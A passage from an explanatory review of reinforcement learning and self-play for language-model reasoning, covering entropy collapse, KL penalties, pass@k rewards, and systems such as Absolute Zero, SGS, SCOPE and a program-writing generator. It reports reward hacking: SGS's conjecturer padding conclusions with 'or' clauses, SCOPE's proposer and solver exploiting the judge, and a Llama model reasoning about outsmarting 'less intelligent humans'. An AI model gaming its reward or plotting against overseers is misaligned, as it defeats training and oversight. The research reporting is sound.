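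*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a less favourable result with chains of algebra problems. The researchers first fine-tuned a model on worked examples and then used reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems. Reinforcement learning extended the skill to longer chains only when the examples had included two-part chains. Otherwise it produced no improvement, although the model could solve the individual problems. The paper acknowledges a tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. The success rate could explain part of the difference, since a model that never completes a chain gets no reward to learn from.

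The tasks used in reinforcement learning also matter. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained to update data structures, such as lists and search trees. One version was trained on single operations, like inserting a number into a list, and the other on sequences in which each operation used the result of the one before. Both trained for the same number of steps.

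Practising single operations improved performance on those operations but often did little for sequences, while practising sequences improved both. The difference was larger when a sequence mixed insertions and deletions, and largest when the model had to work on separate branches and combine their results. Even the model that had practised these branching tasks did much worse on larger ones. Practice on sequences helped only modestly with tasks that required new skills.

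Part of the reason is that errors accumulate. If $\varepsilon$ is the error rate on single operations, He and colleagues prove that the chance of failing a sequence of $T$ operations is at most

$$\Pr[\text{failure}] \le C_T\,\varepsilon$$

The factor $C_T$ is large if the sequence leads to situations that were rare in single-operation practice. Even with ideal practice it equals $T$, as long as the model has some chance of getting through every step. At that value, with a 2% error rate and 30 operations, the bound allows a failure rate of up to 60%, while independent errors would give about 45%. Going from sequences to single operations is easier, because a sequence begins with a single operation. If an early mistake can't be repaired, a model that usually completes the sequence must usually get the first operation right.

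Other experiments gave broadly similar results. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that training on separate mathematical skills improved those skills, but that the gains didn't reliably carry over to problems that needed both. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined existing problems into pairs, so that the answer to one became an input to the other. Training on these pairs instead of the original problems raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three problems from 40% to 69%, and a 14-billion-parameter model's from 70% to 80%.

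Training on longer chains could teach a model only to write longer answers. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, examined this possibility by tracking the structure of arithmetic expressions in the number game Countdown. After reinforcement learning, the model could build expressions with structures not seen in training. It learned expressions that split evenly into parts before those with one long chain, and some uneven structures remained difficult.

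Whether a reliable combination of old skills counts as a new ability depends partly on how "ability" is defined. In the earlier example with 20 choices in a row, raising the chance of getting each choice right from 50% to 95% raises the chance of completing the task from about one in a million to about one in three. The trained model would have a practical ability that its base version lacked, even though every choice was already familiar. A test of short problems could miss this ability.

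### Entropy collapse

Reinforcement learning can narrow a model even when several solutions are equally good. Suppose the model solves a problem by method A 30% of the time and by method B 10% of the time, and both always work. The other 60% of its answers are wrong. Give each of the three outcomes an adjustable score that determines its probability. An exact policy-gradient step then changes the score of outcome $i$ in proportion to

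$$p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward, here 0.4. Method A's score rises by $0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.18$ and B's by only $0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.06$, because A comes up three times as often. By the time the error rate has fallen to 1%, A has a probability of about 95% and B about 4%. The reward never preferred A, but A's initial lead over B has grown from 3:1 to about 24:1.

Losing B doesn't reduce accuracy on this problem, but the model may now fail another problem that only B can solve. If B is so rare that a batch doesn't include it, an update that raises A's probability can also lower B's.

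*Entropy* measures the variety in a policy's outputs:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

A policy's entropy is zero when it always does the same thing. *Entropy collapse* is the loss of variety in the policy's choices during training, until it nearly always makes the same one. The policy then has little chance of discovering anything better.

A model's wording can become more varied while its answers become less varied. Wu and colleagues measured the entropy of both the next token and the final answer. In ProRL, average token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52 while answer entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.66, meaning that more of the model's solutions reached the same answer. This is desirable if that answer is correct, and average accuracy did rise from 54.5% to 65.4%.

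Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's *temperature*, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more likely, until its output was as varied as the base model's. This improved its pass@k slightly, but it still trailed the base model when both were given many attempts. Lower entropy therefore explains only part of the narrowing.

### KL penalties and rewards for pass@k

In theory, a KL penalty towards the base model should preserve alternative solutions. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the formula from the work on Diplomacy multiplies the base model's probability for each correct answer by $e^{1/\lambda}$ before rescaling. With a penalty strength of $\lambda = 0.2$, this factor is about 148. In the example with two methods, A ends up at 74%, B at 25% and wrong answers at 1%. The error rate is the same as without the penalty, but A and B keep their original ratio.

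The same penalty makes very rare solutions hard to learn. If the base model solves a problem once in a million attempts, a factor of 148 raises its success rate to only about 0.015%. ProRL addresses this by periodically replacing the reference copy with a recent version of the model, so the model can change further. In this example, reaching the best policy again after one replacement would raise the success rate to about 2%, and after a second to about 77%. These figures hold only if training finds the rare solution.

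In practice, the KL penalty hasn't reliably protected coverage. When Yue and colleagues added one with a coefficient of 0.001, pass@1 was about the same as without it, but pass@128 was much lower. They don't explain why. The formula describes the best possible policy, and a training run with limited samples may end far from it.

Training can also reward pass@k directly, as Chen, Qin and colleagues proposed in 2025. For a problem with success rate $p$, this multiplies the usual gradient by

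$$\frac{d}{dp}\big[1-(1-p)^k\big] = k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

With $k = 8$, the factor is about 7.5 at a 1% success rate, 0.06 at 50%, and less than one in a million at 90%. This shifts training from problems the model often solves to those it rarely solves. In the opening example with two problems, raising both success rates from 1% to 2% would give a much higher average pass@256 than raising one to 90% while the other falls to zero.

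Within a single problem, the new objective only changes the size of the update, so method A would still become more likely relative to method B at each step. The effect fades sooner because the updates shrink as the success rate rises. The drawback is that these smaller updates do little to move the model from solving a problem half the time to solving it almost always. Training also still needs a first success to reinforce. For problems where every attempt fails, a learner needs another source of information, such as the partial credit in DELTA or the teacher's solutions in a boundary-aware curriculum.

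## Language models that write their own training problems

In the experiments so far, people or a stronger model supplied the hints, partial credit or easier problems that led to a learner's first successes. A model that wrote suitable problems for itself would need less of this help. But it would also need a way to check the answers and an incentive to write problems it can learn from.

### A proposer and a solver

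Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, tried this with agents that move around simulated worlds. They split one agent into two roles, called Alice and Bob. Alice acts for a while, for instance by going through a door and switching off a light, and then stops. Bob must either undo what Alice did or repeat it. Bob loses reward for every step, while Alice earns

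$$R_A = \gamma \max(0,\; t_B - t_A)$$

where $t_A$ and $t_B$ are the numbers of steps that each takes and $\gamma$ is a scaling constant. If Alice takes 5 steps and Bob takes 12, Alice earns $7\gamma$. A task that Bob finishes as quickly as Alice earns nothing, and a needlessly long one costs Alice steps. The reward therefore favours the simplest tasks that Bob can't yet do well.

Alice is a *proposer*, which sets tasks, and Bob is a *solver*, which attempts them. Some papers call the proposer a conjecturer or a challenger. When Bob has to repeat what Alice did, the task can't be impossible, because Alice has just done it. But when a language model writes a mathematics question, the question may have no answer, or the model's own answer may be wrong.

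### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, solve this problem by running code. A single language model plays both roles. As proposer it writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The system then hides one of the three parts from the solver:

- In *deduction*, the solver sees the program and the input and predicts the output.
- In *abduction*, it sees the program and the output and must find an input that produces it.
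- In *induction*, it sees several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and must write the program.

Suppose a program reverses a list and drops the first element, so [1, 2, 3] gives [2, 1]. In deduction, the solver must find that output. In abduction, it must find an input, and any input that produces [2, 1] is correct, including [1, 2, 9]. In induction, the solver writes a program and Python tests it on examples the solver hasn't seen, so a program that only lists the known answers fails. The system throws out programs that crash, use risky software packages or give different outputs when run twice.

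The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. For the proposer's reward, the solver attempts the task several times, and its average success rate $\bar r$ gives

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1 \\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A task the solver gets right once in eight attempts gets a reward of 0.875, and one it gets right four times gets 0.5. The reward is therefore higher for rare successes than at the 50% success rate, where $p(1-p)$ is highest. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) tried a reward that peaks at 50% instead, and final validation accuracy fell by 2%.

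Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on three sets of programming problems and six sets of mathematics problems. The scores below weight programming and mathematics equally.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8% | 46.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 35.0% | 40.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 40.2% | 50.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 40.1% | 53.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0% | 19.2% |

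The 7-billion-parameter coder model beat the best earlier model of its size in the comparison, which scored 48.6% after training on 57,000 mathematics problems. Most of the coder model's gain was in mathematics, where its score rose from 23.9% to 39.1%, although it had practised only on code.

Each model answered each problem only once, so the coder model's rise from 6.7% to 20.0% on AIME 2024 amounts to only four more problems. The starting scores were also low for models of this kind. Self-play raised the plain Qwen2.5-7B from 27.5% to 38.4% in mathematics, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model of the same size that received its developer's usual training after pretraining, scored 37.0%. Conventional training could therefore produce most of the same gain.

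Training the proposer contributed little. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and prompted the proposer without training it, Qwen2.5-7B still scored 45.4%, 1.4 points less than with the full method. The proposer's prompt normally included some of its past tasks and asked for something different. Removing those examples lowered the score more, to 43.8%, and using only deduction tasks lowered it to 43.3%. These results suggest that task variety improved the score more than the reward for difficulty did.

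### What "zero data" leaves in place

"Zero data" means that people supplied no training questions, answers or worked solutions for the self-play stage. The model had already been pretrained on human text and code, which is how it could write programs. The kind of pretraining may matter too. The coder model began 3.6 points behind the plain 7-billion-parameter model in mathematics and finished 0.7 points ahead. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to its stronger programming, though a 0.7-point difference between two models isn't enough to confirm this.

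People also chose Python, the three kinds of task, the prompts for both roles and the rewards. They gave the model one example program, which returns its input unchanged, although they say the process would start without it. AlphaZero also depended on similar human choices, but its network started from random weights.

Zhao and colleagues think such systems still need oversight. The Llama model occasionally wrote disturbing remarks while reasoning, including a plan to "outsmart" both machines and "less intelligent humans".

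### Other sources of truth

Many questions can't be turned into a program. *R-Zero* (Huang and colleagues, 2025) has the model write questions in words and the solver answer each one several times. The most common answer counts as correct. The proposer gets the most reward when half of the solver's answers match that answer, and it loses reward for repeating itself.

The majority answer can be wrong. If the solver gives the same wrong answer 50% of the time and the right one 30% of the time, the vote will usually choose the wrong answer, and training will then make the right one rarer. The proposer's reward makes this worse because it favours questions that divide the solver, and a divided vote is less reliable than a unanimous one.

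In *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), the proposer reads a passage from a document and writes a question whose answer appears there. The solver has to answer without seeing the passage. The document therefore supplies both the answer key and facts the model may not have learned.

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Guertler and colleagues, 2025) is closer to AlphaZero. A language model plays text versions of zero-sum games, such as tic-tac-toe and a tiny form of poker, against itself. Nobody has to write problems, because the opponent's moves keep creating new situations and the rules determine who won. The method's weak point is that skill at these games is of little use by itself, so the habits of reasoning learned in play have to carry over to other tasks. *SPIRAL* reports that they did carry over to mathematics tests.

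| System | Source of problems | Source of truth |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Programs written by the model | Python |
| R-Zero | Questions written by the model | The solver's most common answer |
| SPICE | Questions about documents | The document |
| SPIRAL | The opponent's moves in a fixed game | The rules of the game |

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compares Absolute Zero, R-Zero and SPICE on Qwen3-8B-Base. Across nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning, the model averaged 49.9% before this training, 52.8% with Absolute Zero, 53.7% with R-Zero and 55.4% with SPICE. SPICE's use of documents seems to help, but the figures for Absolute Zero and SPICE come from SPICE's own developers, so the comparison isn't uniform.

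### Variants of a target problem

Formal mathematics has an unusually reliable way to check answers. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, a computer checks every step. The proposer only has to write a statement, and the checker rejects any attempted proof of a false one.

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert et al., 2025) describes how DeepMind's AlphaProof tackles a single problem that it can't solve. A Gemini language model first writes up to millions of variants of the problem. If the problem is an inequality about every whole number $n$, for instance, a variant might cover only even numbers or add a simplifying assumption. AlphaProof then trains on these variants by reinforcement learning, which may enable it to prove the original. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside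 geometry, including the hardest of the competition, after days of computation.

The Gemini model that writes the variants doesn't learn during this process. *STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) trains its proposer along with its prover, but builds new statements from theorems the prover has already proved. This extends what the prover can prove without directing it towards any particular unsolved problem.

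### Self-Guided Self-Play

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) combine the two ideas in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*. Their method, SGS, trains the proposer and aims it at unsolved problems. They ran it for much longer than earlier experiments to test whether self-play keeps working.

The test was a fixed set of 3,323 Lean problems, ranging from school to undergraduate level. The researchers had removed problems that existing provers found easy, along with statements that a prover could disprove or a language model judged to be unprovable. Their starting point was DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model already trained for Lean by reinforcement learning. Three copies of it took the following roles:

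- The *solver* makes eight attempts at each of the 3,323 problems in every round.
- The *conjecturer* reads each unsolved problem and writes one simpler, related problem, which the solver also attempts eight times.
- The *Guide* scores each new problem for relevance and clarity. It doesn't change during training.

If the solver proves a new problem in a share $s$ of its attempts, the conjecturer's reward is

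$$R = R_{\text{solve}} \times R_{\text{guide}}, \qquad R_{\text{solve}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s \text{ is in the top 30\% of the batch} \\ 1-s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The Guide rates relevance from 0 to 5, the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4, and whether the problem contains redundant assumptions (1 if it does, 0 if not). The score is

$$R_{\text{guide}} = \max\big(0,\ \text{relevance} + (2-\text{complexity}) + (1-\text{redundancy})\big)$$

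except that a complexity of 3 or 4 makes it zero. For example, a problem with relevance 4, complexity 1 and no redundant assumptions gets a Guide score of 6. If the solver proves it in two of eight attempts, and that isn't among the batch's easiest, $R_{\text{solve}}$ is 0.75 and the reward is 4.5. The researchers then rescale the rewards in each batch to run from 0 to 1. Because the two parts are multiplied, a problem of ideal difficulty earns nothing if the Guide rejects it.

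### What the long run achieved

Bailey and colleagues first compared three ways of training the solver on the 3,323 problems alone. The best method trained it only on correct proofs of problems that it solved in at most half its attempts. This method became the baseline, and SGS used the same rule for its solver.

They measured the *cumulative solve rate*, the share of problems that the solver had proved at least once so far. To estimate where each method would end up, they fitted a curve to it:

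$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $C$ is the number of proof attempts, $R_0$ is the starting solve rate and $A$ is the upper limit that the solve rate approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the number of attempts at which the solve rate is halfway between $R_0$ and $A$, and $B$ sets how sharply the curve rises.

SGS had a fitted ceiling of 67.1%, 7% above the baseline's, and passed the baseline's ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds. It overtook STP after about a million attempts. SGS also solved almost 10% of the 1,346 problems that the baseline never solved, but it made 8 million attempts to the baseline's 4 million. A second run of the baseline might also have solved a few of these problems by luck, so the fitted curves are a fairer comparison.

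After 6.3 million attempts, the 7-billion-parameter SGS solver had proved more of the problems than the 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did with four attempts at each. But the small model had 1,600 attempts at each problem (eight a round for 200 rounds) and was training on those same problems. The result is useful for someone who wants particular theorems proved and has enough computing power, but it doesn't show that the small model is better at proving new ones.

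The fitted ceiling can't be evidence that a ceiling exists, because the formula assumes one. When Bailey and colleagues refitted the curve to random halves of the data, the estimate of $A$ varied by about 1.1%, and they advise against relying on smaller differences. If the estimate is roughly right, SGS would leave about a third of the problems unsolved however long it ran. Some of these may be impossible to prove because they are false statements that the filters missed. But the estimate doesn't support the hope that this kind of self-play can improve without limit.

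### How the proposer games its reward

Bailey and colleagues then changed one part of the system at a time, or in one case two.

| Version | Problems the conjecturer wrote | Result on the 3,323 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Full SGS | Short and related to the targets | Fitted ceiling of 67.1% |
| No Guide | More of them solvable, but long and convoluted | Fitted ceiling of 65.5% |
| Conjecturer not trained | Soon too easy for the solver | Better than the baseline, worse than no Guide |
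| No Guide, and no unsolved problems in the prompt | Challenging but unrelated to the targets | No better than the baseline |
| Solver trained with CISPO, a relative of GRPO | Nearly all solved always or never | Same ceiling as CISPO without self-play |

In the version without the Guide, only the solve rate counted. After about 4 million attempts, the conjecturer began to write conclusions made of many clauses joined by "or". Fewer than 10% of the original problems have an "or" in the conclusion, but the share among the new problems rose above 80%. The conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the usual length.

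To prove "A or B", it is enough to prove A. Suppose a conclusion joins ten clauses with "or", one easy and nine false or hopeless. A solver that picks a clause at random succeeds 10% of the time, so $R_{\text{solve}}$ is 0.9, close to the maximum. The problem looks challenging from its success rate, but the solver mainly practises finding the easy clause. A conjecturer can set almost any success rate by adding or removing clauses, without any new mathematics. The solver in this version had more usable training problems than in full SGS but proved fewer of the targets.

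The gap between 67.1% and 65.5% is only slightly larger than the uncertainty of the fit, but SGS was also ahead at every point in the actual run. The gap may understate the problem, because the collapse began late and convoluted problems would have taken up a larger share of a longer run.

The Guide avoided this collapse partly because the researchers had anticipated it. During a long trial run, they read the generated problems, noted their flaws and told the Guide to give such problems lower scores. The rubric lists conclusions with several unrelated "or" clauses as a fault. "Self-guidance" therefore includes a good deal of human guidance, and a conjecturer might learn to exploit a weakness that the rubric doesn't cover. Bailey and colleagues expect that harder problems would require training the Guide as well.

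Showing the conjecturer unsolved problems seems to have mattered more than the Guide. Without the Guide, SGS still clearly beat the baseline. When the researchers also stopped showing the conjecturer these problems, the advantage disappeared, even though the conjecturer still wrote many problems of suitable difficulty.

The untrained conjecturer failed because it kept drawing problems from the same range while the solver improved, so fewer and fewer were worth practising. AlphaProof also uses a fixed model to generate variants, but this may matter less because each run concentrates on a single target.

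With CISPO, the solver failed first. Its entropy collapsed, and it then proved most problems either on every attempt or on none. The conjecturer can earn reward only for problems that the solver proves on some attempts and not others, so it was left with no signal to learn from.

### Whether self-play widens coverage

Bailey and colleagues counted problems solved during training. Chae and colleagues instead compared Absolute Zero's 3- and 7-billion-parameter coder models with their base models on pass@k, using programming and AIME problems. The trained models solved more problems when given few attempts, but the base models solved more when given many. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern for ordinary RLVR. However, the base models' lead at large $k$ wasn't statistically significant, so self-play may preserve coverage better than training on a fixed set of problems. Chae and colleagues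 suggest that this is because the supply of problems keeps changing.

They also argue that self-play can never reach solutions to which the base model gives zero probability, but in practice almost no solution has a probability of exactly zero. It is more useful to ask whether self-play can make a one-in-a-million solution common, and one way to try is to write easier problems that lead up to a target problem. Absolute Zero had no target problems, so its results don't test this method. SGS did, but Bailey and colleagues didn't report how many of the extra problems it solved the original model could have solved with the same number of attempts at each. They did draw more samples from the original model as a second baseline, and SGS outperformed it overall.

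Entropy also fell during Absolute Zero's training. It fell more slowly when Chae and colleagues trained only the solver, perhaps because when both roles are trained, their updates act on the same network.

### What a closed loop can run out of

In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) offer a general explanation of why these systems stall. They argue that more synthetic data helps only if it contains more structure that the model can still learn. They measure this structure with epiplexity, which Finzi and colleagues introduced.

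A model can teach itself something because some tasks are much easier to set than to solve. For example, it can multiply two large primes and ask for the factors of the product, which take far more computation to find. Absolute Zero's abduction tasks work the same way because running a program forwards is easier than working out an input from an output. The solver learns nothing if the gap in difficulty between setting and solving is too small, and the answers look like noise if it is too large. Liu and colleagues conclude that the proposer must improve with the solver, that the model's size or thinking time must grow, and that the system must keep looking for new material outside itself.

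Liu and colleagues' experiments support their explanation of the problem better than their proposed solution. Of Absolute Zero's three kinds of task, induction had by far the most learnable structure, and stronger proposers generally wrote tasks with more of it. Over repeated rounds of self-play, the amount fluctuated sharply instead of rising. But they didn't build a system that raises it steadily, and they acknowledge that learnable structure need not be useful for the task at hand. The "or" clauses would be a good test case for the measure, because they gave the solver something learnable but of little use.

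SGS is consistent with part of the argument. It kept improving for 200 rounds with a fixed list of 3,323 problems as its only outside material. When the conjecturer no longer had access to that list, self-play added no benefit.

Yu, Liang and colleagues tested how much a small amount of human material helps. Their method, R-Few, starts from R-Zero and adds 1% or 5% of a collection of 232,000 questions from the web. The proposer's prompt includes up to five of these questions as examples. The solver trains on questions of medium difficulty, drawn from both the web questions and the proposer's new ones. On the nine tests mentioned earlier, Qwen3-8B-Base reached 55.1% with 1% of the collection and 56.7% with 5%. R-Zero reached 53.7%, and a model trained on the full collection reached 56.0%.

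The examples also made the proposer more stable. In R-Zero, the variety of word pairs in the questions fell by almost half within 50 training steps. It then recovered, but only because the questions had become extremely long, and longer text contains more distinct pairs. Some of the apparent rise in difficulty also came from this wordiness. R-Few's questions stayed steady in length and variety.

Five per cent of the collection is still about 11,600 questions, more than the total used in some of the reinforcement learning runs discussed earlier. The comparison also lacks a model trained on those questions alone, so it's hard to tell how much of the gain came from better self-play and how much from ordinary practice on human questions.

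In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) measured how varied a proposer's questions are. They asked several models for 1,000 questions each and estimated how many distinct kinds the questions covered. Without examples in the prompt, the estimates for the two most varied models, DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.5, were about 12 and 11 kinds. When the prompts drew on a full set of 175 human-written examples, the estimate rose to 29, compared with 20 for the examples themselves. A small set of human-written examples can thus lead a model to write questions that are more varied than the examples, though variety alone doesn't make questions useful for training.

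### Tasks without exact answers

Python can't check an essay or a travel plan, so *SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) replaces the verifier with a *rubric*, a list of specific requirements that a good answer should meet. The proposer reads a Wikipedia article and writes a task based on it, such as a long question or a request for a summary. The judge, a frozen copy of the original model, reads the same article, writes the rubric and then marks the solver's answers. The solver sees only the task and must search for the information it needs.

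The solver's reward depends mainly on the share of requirements it meets. The proposer's reward is highest when the solver meets half of them on average, but only if checks confirm that the task names things clearly enough to look up and depends on the article.

| Model | Before training | SCOPE, three rounds | Trained on about 9,000 curated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4% | 34.8% | 33.4% |
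| Qwen3-8B | 37.7% | 43.1% | 41.5% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 30.7% | 38.5% | 39.0% |

These are averages over eight sets of open-ended tasks. As in SGS, the proposer had to keep learning. When Kwan and colleagues froze it after the first round, Qwen3-8B gained 0.8 points over the next two rounds, compared with 3.4 when the proposer kept training. By then the solver was meeting 71% of the requirements on the frozen proposer's tasks, so they were too easy to be good practice.

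A model that marks its own work may reward its own mistakes. SCOPE reduces this risk by giving the judge an article that the solver hasn't seen, so its rubric can require dates, names and amounts that the model didn't have to know beforehand. The quality of the rubric mattered more than the marking. When a 4-billion-parameter model wrote the rubrics instead of the 8-billion-parameter judge, the average score fell by 2.8 points, because the smaller model often left out specific facts and wrote requirements that any answer on the topic would meet. Changing the size of the model that did the marking changed the average by at most 0.7 points.

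The proposer and the solver both learned to exploit the judge when Kwan and colleagues removed a safeguard. Without the two checks, the proposer drifted towards generic tasks that ignored the article, and Qwen3-8B scored 37.4% after three rounds. Without a penalty on long answers, the solver wrote longer and longer ones, because the judge tended to prefer longer text, and the score fell to 32.8%. Both scores are below the model's 37.7% before training. Neither failure was visible after two rounds, when all the versions still had similar scores.

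Yu, Mou and colleagues tested nine model judges on 150 cases in which length, formatting or a confident tone could mislead the judge about which answer was better. Without a rubric, the judges chose correctly in 36% to 54% of cases, no better than chance. With a rubric, they chose correctly in 64% to 84%. A judge that is wrong in a fifth of cases may be accurate enough to compare two finished models, but training keeps pushing the solver towards whatever the judge overrates.

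GPT-5.4-mini scored SCOPE's open-ended tests and, as another language model, may share some of the judge's preferences. The gains on short factual questions are more reassuring, because style has less effect on those scores. Qwen2.5-7B's score on these questions rose from 45.9% to 59.7%, although SCOPE had trained it only on open-ended tasks. However, each role trained for only 60 steps in total, while the conjecturer in SGS took millions of attempts to discover the use of "or".

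## Self-play that starts from no data

Absolute Zero and SGS started from language models that could already write programs or proofs, so their results can't show whether self-play needs a model with those skills. A stricter test starts with random weights and no examples. AlphaZero started that way, but in games with fixed rules and a clear winner. Cowsik and colleagues tried it for prediction in general. They started with two randomly initialized networks, one that wrote programs and one that trained only on the output of those programs. They then measured how well the second network could predict text, images and sound.

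### Learning to predict from random programs

The idea comes from *Solomonoff induction*, a theoretical method for predicting any sequence that a program could produce. The method runs every possible program and keeps those whose output matches the sequence so far. A program $\ell$ bits long gets a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so shorter programs count more, and the method predicts whichever next bit has more total weight. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. If the shortest program that produces the sequence is $N$ bits long, its weight of $2^{-N}$ is never eliminated, so the method makes at most $N$ mistakes.

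Nobody can carry this out, because there are infinitely many programs and some never stop. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, approximated it by generating short programs at random, running them for a limited time, and training networks to predict the output. Larger networks did better, and large transformers could apply what they had learned to other kinds of sequence. Most random programs do nothing interesting, but the researchers raised the yield of "interesting" ones 137-fold by changing how they sampled programs.

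Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, passed random characters through neural networks with random weights. Although the input was noise, the networks' output was partly predictable because certain characters and patterns recurred. Transformers trained on this output predicted unfamiliar datasets better than chance, and larger transformers were more accurate. On some datasets, the transformers also beat a simple model that counts which characters tend to follow others.

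In both experiments, the recipe for producing training data stayed the same however much the learner improved. Cowsik and colleagues made it adapt.

### The generator and the learner

The system consists of two transformers of the same design. The *generator* writes programs for a tiny universal computer, one that could in principle run any computation. Its language has eight one-character instructions for moving along a row of memory cells, changing a cell's value by one, looping, and reading or printing a byte (a number from 0 to 255). For example, `+[.++]` sets a cell to 1, then repeatedly prints it and adds 2, which gives 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. The *learner* receives only the printed bytes and predicts each one from those before it.

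In each round, the generator writes about a thousand new programs and the computer runs them. The learner takes one training step on their output, plus output from some older programs and from slightly altered copies of good ones. The generator then gets a reward for each program and updates using a method based on GRPO, with a KL penalty that pulls it back towards writing instructions at random.

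The learner isn't trained by reward, so it doesn't need a first success before it can start learning. Every byte it predicts gives it an error to reduce, however bad the prediction. The generator can't write an invalid program, because the machine ignores unmatched brackets and wraps around at the ends of its memory. Training can start from random weights partly because the researchers chose a task on which even a random network gets useful feedback.

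### Why difficulty is the wrong reward

Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding programs whose output was hard to predict. But a program can print the random bytes that the computer's "read" instruction supplies. Any predictor's loss on these bytes averages at least 8 bits each, because all 256 values are equally likely. The generator would receive a high reward for this forever, and the learner would learn nothing from it.

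The reward they settled on measures whether a program's output would push the learner in a direction in which it has already been moving:

$$r = \Big|\big\langle \nabla_\theta L(y;\theta_{\text{now}}),\; P\odot(\theta_{\text{past}}-\theta_{\text{now}})\big\rangle\Big|$$

Here $L$ is the learner's loss on the output $y$, and $\theta_{\text{past}}$ is the learner's parameters from halfway through the training so far, so at round 1,000 they are the parameters from round 500. $P$ weights each parameter by the size of the step the optimiser would take. The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the results.

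Suppose a learner has two parameters, and since the halfway point the first has risen by 0.4 and the second hasn't changed. Ignoring $P$, a program whose output has the gradient (−0.5, 0.1) gets a reward of 0.2, because it would push the first parameter further up. A program with the gradient (0, 0.5) gets no reward, because the learner has made no progress in that direction. If the learner already predicts an output perfectly, the gradient and the reward are both zero. Random bytes produce a gradient, but across millions of parameters it points in no consistent direction and mostly cancels out.

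Cowsik and colleagues compared several rewards using a learner with 1 million parameters. The table gives the learner's loss, in bits per byte, on data it had not trained on. Assigning equal probability to every byte value would give a loss of 8.

| Reward for the generator | Web text | Images | 8-bit audio | Melodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with learning since the halfway point | 5.34 | 5.96 | 2.27 | 2.20 |
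| The same rewards, shuffled among programs | 5.96 | 7.14 | 2.91 | 3.26 |
| Agreement with the latest step only | 6.39 | 7.22 | 3.39 | 3.35 |
| Actual fall in loss after an update | 7.40 | 7.59 | 3.67 | 4.14 |
| No generator, random programs | 7.75 | 7.83 | 3.93 | 7.09 |
| Reward with its sign reversed | 10.62 | 10.59 | 7.67 | 11.00 |

In the second row, shuffling the rewards removes any connection between a program and its reward, yet the learner kept about 74% of the gain over random programs on text and 37% on images. Cowsik and colleagues take the drop in performance as proof that the reward matters, and it clearly does, especially for images. But something else in the system must account for much of the improvement on text. One candidate is how the system picks programs to alter. It draws evenly from groups sorted by length and loop nesting depth, so long and complicated programs are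 picked more often than they would be by chance, whatever the reward.

### Results on natural data

For the main experiment, the researchers trained models of several sizes and tested them on web text, computer code, images, speech, melodies, DNA and formal mathematics. The models never trained on any of these. For each amount of computing, the researchers took the best combination of model size, training length and number of models averaged together, and fitted

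$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ is compute and $E$ is a floor that the loss approaches. The loss fell along a curve of this shape on all the kinds of data. On text, the exponent $\alpha$ was 0.123, so ten times the compute removes about a quarter of the loss above the floor. Exponents reported for models trained directly on text range from 0.048 to 0.099, or a reduction of 10% to 20%. Self-play also had higher exponents on images and audio, and lower ones on C code and formal mathematics.

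An exponent measures how fast the loss approaches its floor, but not how low that floor is. A model that has never seen English has a much higher floor on English text. On DNA, self-play's exponent of 0.435 is far above the published range of 0.01 to 0.06, but this may reflect an easy pattern in the data. In the DNA file, the four bases appear in long runs of upper or lower case. A model that knows only that there are eight symbols would have a loss of 3 bits, and one that also knows the case would have a loss of 2. The 1-million-parameter learner's loss was 2.29, which it could have reached by learning little about the data beyond these runs.

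Training on random programs from the same language improved performance much more slowly than training on the generator's programs. By round 512, after roughly half a million new programs, self-play runs had produced Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic and cubic sequences. The researchers found none of these among 164 million random programs. In another test, they trained new learners on programs from different stages of the generator's training. Those whose data included later stages predicted text, audio and images better, so the generator had learned to write more useful programs.

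A third source of data was random grammars, which build strings by repeatedly replacing symbols according to rules. Training on this data beat self-play on text and code, but did much worse on images, music, audio and speech. Grammars suit language because they produce nested phrases and repeated words. A person who knows what the model is for can therefore still choose better synthetic data than self-play produces.

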